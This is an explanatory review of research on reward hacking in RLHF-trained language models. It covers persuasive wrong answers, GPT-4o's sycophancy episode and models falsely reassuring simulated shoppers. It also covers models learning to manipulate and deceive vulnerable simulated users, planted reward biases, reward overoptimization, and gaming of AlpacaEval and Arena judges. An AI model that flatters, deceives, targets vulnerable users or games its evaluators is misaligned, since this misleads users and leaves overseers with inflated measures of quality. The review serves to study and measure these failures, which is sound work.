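Other researchers later inspected the code, re-ran part of the study and posted a critique on a forum. They found that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens before passing it to the policy. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened passages, classified 86% to 89% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage. So the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check whether its answer was right. In the critics' re-runs of the original setup, the policies answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

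The critics then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. This required a newer base model that could read longer inputs. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore seems to explain most of the failure to learn the task, but the model or the prompts also affected the original result.

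The critics re-ran only one of the three settings, the passages with the general reward model. They argue that the task-specific reward model has the same flaw, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. They inspected the programming setup but didn't retrain the policy. That setup truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

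They also used no human evaluators. Their corrected policy still got 28% of questions wrong, and they didn't measure whether people found those answers more convincing than the starting model's wrong answers. A policy could become more accurate overall and more persuasive when it is wrong.

The original researchers replied that the reward models' limits were part of the design. They argued that people who judge answers under time pressure can't read long sources either, and that many developers shorten inputs to save compute. They had not instructed the policy to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so. The critics objected that the paper doesn't mention the shortened passages or the reward model's lack of access to them.

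The reply is partly right, since reward models must score many answers that they can't check. But the paper presents its results as a consequence of standard RLHF, and few developers would deliberately train a model on questions about text that it can't see. The passage results better support the narrower claim that training favours convincing arguments when neither the policy nor the reward model can determine the right answer. The critique affects the programming results less, but the reward in those experiments was a pair of tests, so they provide little evidence about biases that reward models learn from human preferences.

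### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the updated model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

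According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to launch because of the users' response.

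This is the best-known case of a deployed model becoming more sycophantic, but OpenAI's accounts don't measure how much sycophancy rose. OpenAI also made several changes at once, so its accounts can't isolate the cause. Withdrawing the update removed the behaviour, which suggests that something in the update caused it, but not that the ratings did.

OpenAI's explanation also complicates the view that reward models generally favour agreement. If the explanation is right, the main reward signal discouraged sycophancy, and sycophancy became a problem when other signals weakened its influence.

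Thumbs-up ratings may be especially prone to this problem because they come from the person the model is flattering. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers. Someone who writes a prompt based on a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it, while an independent annotator may not. If the conjecture is right, findings about user ratings may overstate the risk from ordinary annotation.

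### Sycophancy can rise on some prompts and fall on others

Shapira and colleagues tested whether a reward model's bias predicts what optimisation does. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply by asking "Are you sure?" For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

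They then applied best-of-N sampling. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on questions where the reward model gave higher scores to answers that endorsed the error, and less sycophantic on the others.

This comparison works as a control because the rise appeared only where the reward favoured agreement. Part of the result is nearly guaranteed, since a reward model that prefers agreeing answers will usually select them. But the researchers had measured this preference on answers from a different model, which had followed instructions to agree or disagree, so the measurement might not have predicted the effect on ordinary answers. The result easily meets the quality criterion, because endorsing a factual error makes an answer worse.

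The result also shows how an average can hide exploitation. If sycophancy rises by 20 percentage points on 35% of questions and falls by 11 on the rest, the overall rate will hardly change. A researcher who looks only at that rate will report that optimisation had no effect.

Best-of-N sampling does not train the policy, but Shapira and colleagues also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, and it was more sycophantic afterward. The comparison did not include a second run with a different reward, so it does not establish what caused the increase.

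### Telling customers what they want to hear

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama models trained to satisfy customers in a simulated shop. The user wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the price, so the assistant had to provide the other details. In the main test, the information available to the assistant confirmed the feature, ruled it out or left it unknown. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model said that the product had the feature.

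| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common. Before training, the assistant's information supported 73% of its claims that a product had the feature. After training, it supported only 39%, not much more than the 33% it would have supported if the assistant had always said yes.

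Liang and colleagues also tested whether the policy had become worse at recognising the facts or merely less likely to report them. They define a "bullshit index":

$$\text{BI} = 1 - \left|\,\mathrm{corr}(p, y)\,\right|$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to a statement when it answers a multiple-choice question, and $y$ is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says false. The index is near 0 when the model's claims follow its probabilities and near 1 when the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the trained model could still recognise the truth but had become less committed to reporting it, though multiple-choice probabilities are only a rough measure of what a model has learned.

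They then looked for four kinds of misleading language. Empty rhetoric is fluent text without substance. Paltering is misleading someone with statements that are literally true. Weasel words are vague qualifiers such as "many experts say", and unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence. They looked first in the shop and then in two other sets of prompts. In BullshitEval, AI assistants in 100 different roles are asked for advice, and the other set concerns politics. The table gives the increase in each kind of language after training, apparently in percentage points.

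| | Shop | BullshitEval | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Paltering | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

The increases were much smaller outside the shop, so the policy may mostly have learned to sell. But some increase remained on prompts unrelated to shopping.

These labels are much less reliable than the checks against product information. A language model assigned them, and it matched the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time. But the human judges' agreement with one another was only 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With so little agreement about what counts as empty rhetoric, a measured increase in it is hard to interpret.

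The harm to users also varied by kind of language. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind reduced the value of users' decisions, with the other three held constant. Empty rhetoric had no clear effect before or after training. The estimated harm from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the harm from unverified claims stayed at a little over 0.5. Weasel words did some harm before training but no detectable harm afterwards.

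The same group's earlier paper, *RLHS* (2025), which produced the trained models, includes a control. In standard training, the reward depended on how satisfied customers were immediately after the conversation. Satisfaction rose steadily, while the real value of their decisions fell and eventually became negative. In the control, the feedback came after a simulation of what happened next. Models trained this way told customers when a product did not meet their requirements, and customers made better decisions.

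The reward is based on a customer's satisfaction before they discover the truth, so a pleasant lie is rewarded as much as good news. This links the false claims to the reward. It is less clear that the reward caused the other changes in language, because for those Liang and colleagues mainly compare the trained models with their starting versions.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found a similar problem when they used simulated users' approval as the reward. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else appropriately. An ordinary quality check could easily miss this behavior, because a random sample of 100 conversations would include no vulnerable users 13% of the time and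 usually only a few otherwise.

Both studies used users' approval as the reward, so they resemble the GPT-4o episode more than training on comparisons by paid annotators. They also used simulations, and simulated customers may be easier to please or mislead than real ones.

### Planting a bias on purpose

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested the link between a reward model and a policy more cleanly by creating the bias themselves. They removed every comparison containing bold text or lists from a dataset, then added a few in which the better answer differed from the worse one only in using one of these formats. When comparisons favouring lists made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for an answer with a list rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of comparisons favouring bold text raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

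The researchers then trained copies of one Llama model with DPO, using different reward models to choose the best and worst of five answers to each prompt. The starting model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and training with the biased reward models increased both. Because the researchers had planted the bias, they knew how the reward models differed, which is rarely possible when a bias arises naturally.

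The experiment shows that a small flaw in the comparisons can pass through a reward model into a policy, even for a feature other than length. However, formatting, like length, is easy to count and change, so the result is weaker evidence about persuasiveness.

### Grading the evidence

The table applies the four criteria to each feature. "False reassurance" means telling a customer, without grounds, that a product has a feature.

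| Feature | Compared before and after | Feature rose | Quality did not rise to match | Control on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive wrong answers | Yes | Yes | Disputed for passages | Yes, but in a flawed setup |
| Agreement with users' errors | Yes | Yes, on some prompts | Yes | For best-of-N only |
| False reassurance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a simulation |
| Empty rhetoric and vagueness | Yes | Yes, but with unreliable labels | Unclear | No |
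| Confident tone | Yes, in one small run | No | Does not apply | No rise to explain |
| Bold text and lists | Yes | Yes | Not established | Yes, with a planted bias |

The evidence of exploitation is strongest for false reassurance, but the reward in that case was customer satisfaction in a simulated shop. For reward models trained on ordinary comparisons, the evidence is strongest for agreement with users' errors. That bias existed before anyone looked for it, and it predicted where best-of-N sampling would make answers worse.

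The evidence is thinnest for a confident tone, although the penalty on hedging was among the most consistent biases in reward models. In the run in the table, the confidence the policy reported didn't change until the researchers penalised length. Reported confidence can stay the same while the policy drops phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". The shop policy made unsupported claims much more often, but it also used more weasel words, so its tone didn't simply become more confident.

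Emphatic wording is a separate matter, because the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested would reward a policy more for dropping its hedges than for claiming certainty.

It looks feasible to test directly whether policies exploit a reward model's penalty on hedging, because researchers can already remove most of that penalty. They could train two copies of a policy, one against the original reward model and one against the corrected version, and compare how often each hedges when its answer is right and when it is wrong. If only the first copy stopped hedging its wrong answers, and it was no more accurate than the second, the experiment would meet all four criteria.

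## How to read reported reward and win-rate gains

Reported reward gains are usually measured with the reward model that the policy was trained against, so a large gain shows that the optimisation worked but is weak evidence that the answers improved.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

Asking people for new judgements at every stage of training is too expensive, so in 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaced human annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. The researchers used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They optimised against a smaller model's score, the proxy reward, and tracked the gold reward.

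The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N sampling, the gain in gold reward followed this curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from the starting model's, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that rate. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, for example, picking the best of 6 answers gains about 0.7 points of gold reward, the best of 43 gains 0.83, and the best of 630 gains 0.7 again. The proxy reward would be much higher at 630 than at 6, although the answers would be equally good.

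It is tempting to apply a discount, for example by counting half of any reward gain as real. This would work if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. The real share of the gain would then be:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the variances were equal, half of the gain would be real. But the gold reward fell in the experiments, which this model doesn't allow, so it isn't safe to reduce every reported gain by the same fraction. A KL penalty isn't much reassurance either, because in these experiments it acted like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was no better with the penalty than without it, though the researchers suspect this result depends on their training settings.

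More comparison data helped, but the 2022 paper found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in gold reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward. If $p$ is 0.001, then 30,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.9 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow 3.6. Ten times as much data raises the ceiling by a quarter. With 300,000 comparisons, allowing a KL divergence above 6.4 doesn't raise the ceiling at all and only leaves more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

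Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They selected and reweighted sampled answers without training a policy. The best gold reward they could reach grew roughly as the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, growth proportional to $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form.

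A reported reward gain is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the number of comparisons and the KL divergence. Even these experiments may be too optimistic, because both use a reward model as the gold standard. If the gold model favours a confident tone and the proxy has learned the same preference, exploiting that tone counts as real improvement.

### Win rates adjusted for length

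AlpacaEval is a widely used benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with baseline answers, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length could change the result. When the baseline model was told to answer with as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. Asking for concise answers lowered it to 22.9%.

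Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both systems wrote answers of equal length. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} \;+\; \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}}_{\text{length}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ is the baseline, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The $\tanh$ function flattens large differences. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of three counts as 0.995, so extra length soon has little further effect. The last term accounts for differences in prompt difficulty. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting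 probabilities over all prompts.

The table shows win rates before and after the correction, when the researchers asked each model to be concise, gave it no instruction about length, or asked it to be detailed.

| | Concise | No instruction | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
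| Mixtral 8x7B, length-controlled | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction removed almost all of the effect for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher with detailed answers than with concise ones. The detailed answers may have been more useful, or they may have had some other feature that raised the judge's scores.

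The correction also changed the leaderboard rankings. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A small open model using best-of-16 sampling, whose answers were about a quarter longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The largest drops in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues think this is consistent with those models having exploited the benchmark's length bias.

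Controlling for length raised the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured length more than people did. It can't show that the remaining gains are real, because people and GPT-4 Turbo may both be swayed by features that the regression leaves out.

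A developer can also game the length correction. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the rest and close to the baseline in length. The raw win rate was 3.7%. A plain version of the regression attributed the losses to shortness and gave a corrected win rate of 25.9%. Adding a restriction on the length term reduced this to 12.2%.

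Later in 2024, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* reported a far more effective attack. Zheng and colleagues replied to every AlpacaEval prompt with the same text, which answered none of them and was designed to confuse the judge. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a text, but the result shows that a model can achieve a high length-controlled win rate without answering any of the prompts.

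### Adjusting people's votes for style and tone

Human judges are harder to trick in this way, but their votes also depend on style. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, turns its users' votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added terms for style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the ratings of the two models, $z_k$ is the difference between their answers in style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight of that feature in the votes. Each $z_k$ is the difference between the two amounts divided by their sum, then normalised. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens therefore differ much more on this measure than answers of 500 and 520 tokens.

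In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and five categories of tone, which a Gemini model assigned. In the table of weights, the first three columns come from the 2024 analysis and the last from the 2025 one.

| | Length only | Formatting only | Length and formatting | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
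| Headers | – | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | – | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | – | – | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | – | – | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | – | – | – | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | – | – | – | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | – | – | – | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | – | – | – | −0.003 |

Length has by far the largest weight. Between two equally rated models, a one-unit advantage in length gives a model a 56% chance of winning, while a one-unit advantage in very positive tone gives it less than 51%.

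A feature with a small weight can still matter for a model that uses it heavily. In 2024, adjusting for both length and formatting moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th, GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Adjusting for formatting alone helped Claude 3 Opus more than adjusting for length alone.

The tone adjustment lowered the rank of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Emojis alone can't explain the model's popularity, since their weight is close to zero.

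The tone categories reflect content as well as style. In LMArena's example of a "very negative" answer, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model correctly answers that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. Adjusting for tone will therefore also adjust for some of the difference between models that correct users and models that play along. None of the five categories measures confidence, so an answer with a neutral tone can still be far too confident.

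Arena continues to add corrections. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records two from May 2026, which apply to battles that interrupt an ordinary chat. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left. The other corrects for an advantage held by models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, but its leaderboard dataset has no version that controls for tone.

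Arena also began ranking models with reward models based on millions of its users' votes in July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. Such a ranking is closer to a reward score than to an independent win rate. A policy trained on similar votes may share these reward models' biases and so look better than it is.

### How strong would an unmeasured feature have to be?

A regression can't adjust for a feature that nobody has measured, but a reader can calculate how strong such a feature would have to be to explain a result. Log-odds are convenient for this because the contributions of different features can be added together. A win rate $w$ corresponds to log-odds of $\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$, so 50% is 0 and 60% is 0.405.

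Suppose a trained policy beats its starting model 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.405, and a regression attributes 0.20 of that to length. The remaining 0.205 corresponds to a length-controlled win rate of 55.1%. If a more confident tone, which the regression didn't measure, accounts for another 0.15, only 0.055 remains, and the win rate falls to 51.4%. If the effect of tone were as large as that of length, almost all of the gain would disappear.

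With 805 prompts, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points. A controlled win rate of 55.1% would still be a detectable improvement, but 51.4% could easily arise by chance between two equally good models.

Statisticians call this kind of calculation sensitivity analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett's 2020 paper *Making Sense of Sensitivity* develops it for linear regression. A researcher calculates how strong an unmeasured variable would have to be, compared with a measured one, to overturn the conclusion. This turns a vague worry into a claim about size that people can debate with evidence, though it doesn't show that the unmeasured variable exists.

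In the 2025 Arena regression, the weight on very positive tone is 12% of the weight on length. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to mark which of two answers showed more of a given trait, then measured how far those labels agreed with people's votes beyond chance. On general Arena data, agreement was 0.16 for verbosity, 0.10 for confident statements and −0.05 for admitting uncertainty. By that measure, confidence matters about 60% as much as length.

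If the policy's tone had changed as much as its length, applying the first ratio would reduce the controlled win rate from 55.1% to 54.5%, and applying the second would reduce it to 52.0%. Neither would erase the gain, although several such features together might. The ratios differ partly because one concerns cheerfulness and the other confidence, and partly because Findeis and colleagues didn't hold length constant. Longer answers have room for more confident statements, so some of the 0.10 is probably due to length.

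This overlap also complicates the subtraction. When a regression includes length but not tone, the weight on length includes the part of tone's effect that is correlated with length. In the Arena figures, adding length to the regression cut the apparent effect of lists by almost three quarters, from a weight of 0.111 to 0.031.

The table again uses the policy with the 60% win rate. In every row, tone contributes 0.15 in total, and the regression attributes 0.20 to length.

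| Relation between length and confidence | Effect of tone on the length term | Win rate after removing both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.4% |
| Longer answers sound more confident | +0.06 | 52.9% |
| Longer answers sound less confident | −0.06 | 49.9% |

In the second row, the length control has already removed 0.06 of the tone effect, so subtracting the full 0.15 would subtract that 0.06 twice. In the third row, longer answers contain more hedging, so the regression underestimates how much length raises the judge's score and removes too little for it. The whole gain in that row comes from style.

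These figures are approximate, because a real judge's preferences vary between prompts and the average of the log-odds isn't the log-odds of the average win rate. They are good enough to show whether a gain is robust. An 80% win rate has log-odds of 1.39, and a hidden feature would need to be about six times as strong as length in this example to explain the gain that remains after controlling for length.

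### When a control removes real quality

An adjustment for length can also remove too much. In an example from LMSYS, one model explains its steps on a reasoning question, which makes its answer longer and may also make it better. The regression attributes to length any part of the improvement that correlates with length. If half of the 0.20 attributed to length in the worked example were due to useful content, the fair win rate would be 57.6% instead of 55.1%. Depending on this and the possible tone effect, the same reported 60% could represent a solid improvement or almost none.

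A length-controlled win rate is also slightly artificial. It estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's, but users receive the answers at the length the model writes them. Someone who wants a thorough explanation loses something when the model is brief.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, warn that correcting an automatic judge may make it agree less with people if the correction removes the effect of a feature that both value. They model the judge's score as a multiple of the human score plus a term for features such as length or sentiment, and correct only the difference between the judge and people. This is sensible for predicting human votes, but it would not remove a preference for persuasive errors that people and the judge share equally.

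Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem, because a persuasive style can't make a wrong letter or number correct. They sometimes confirm that a gain is real. For example, in the critics' corrected re-run of the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training against an ordinary reward model made the policy much more accurate. Whatever else the policy learned, adjusting for style should not erase that gain in accuracy.

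### What a report should contain

Any report of a reward or win-rate gain should include accuracy on questions with known answers, some of them open-ended. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, accuracy fell on TriviaQA's open-ended questions but not on the multiple-choice test MMLU, so a report that included only MMLU would have missed the loss. Since July 2026, Arena has ranked models by factual accuracy as well as by votes, and in October it added an index of how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely or deceptively claim to have completed a task.

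Many useful answers, such as advice and explanations, have no answer key. Experts should judge these without knowing which system wrote them, and with enough time and access to sources to check the claims. Findeis and colleagues compared experts, other annotators and GPT-4 Turbo on the same data. Agreement with the more verbose answer was 0.30 and 0.32 for two sets of expert judgements, 0.37 for both sets of non-expert judgements and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Experts were somewhat less drawn to long answers but still preferred them, so their verdicts also need a length control.

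A report of reward or win-rate gains should also say how the policy's own answers changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring drift in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, using at least two reference policies and either best-of-N sampling or actual training. They prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can look the same whether a correction removed a bias or merely moved it to another feature, so such scores can't replace these measurements.

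The report should give confidence separately for right and wrong answers, and agreement separately for users who are right and users who are mistaken, because averages can hide changes in calibration and sycophancy. For example, a policy that becomes more confident when it is right and less confident when it is wrong has improved, even though its average confidence may not have changed. OpenAI had favourable user ratings for its GPT-4o update but no such measurement of sycophancy.

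Once the drift is known, a reader can estimate how much tone contributes to the win rate. Suppose rewriting experiments show that one standard deviation of extra confidence raises the log-odds of the judge preferring a response by 0.3. If the policy's confidence rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, tone accounts for about 0.03, and subtracting it lowers the length-controlled win rate only from 55.1% to 54.4%. A rise of half a standard deviation would account for 0.15 and lower the rate to 51.4%.
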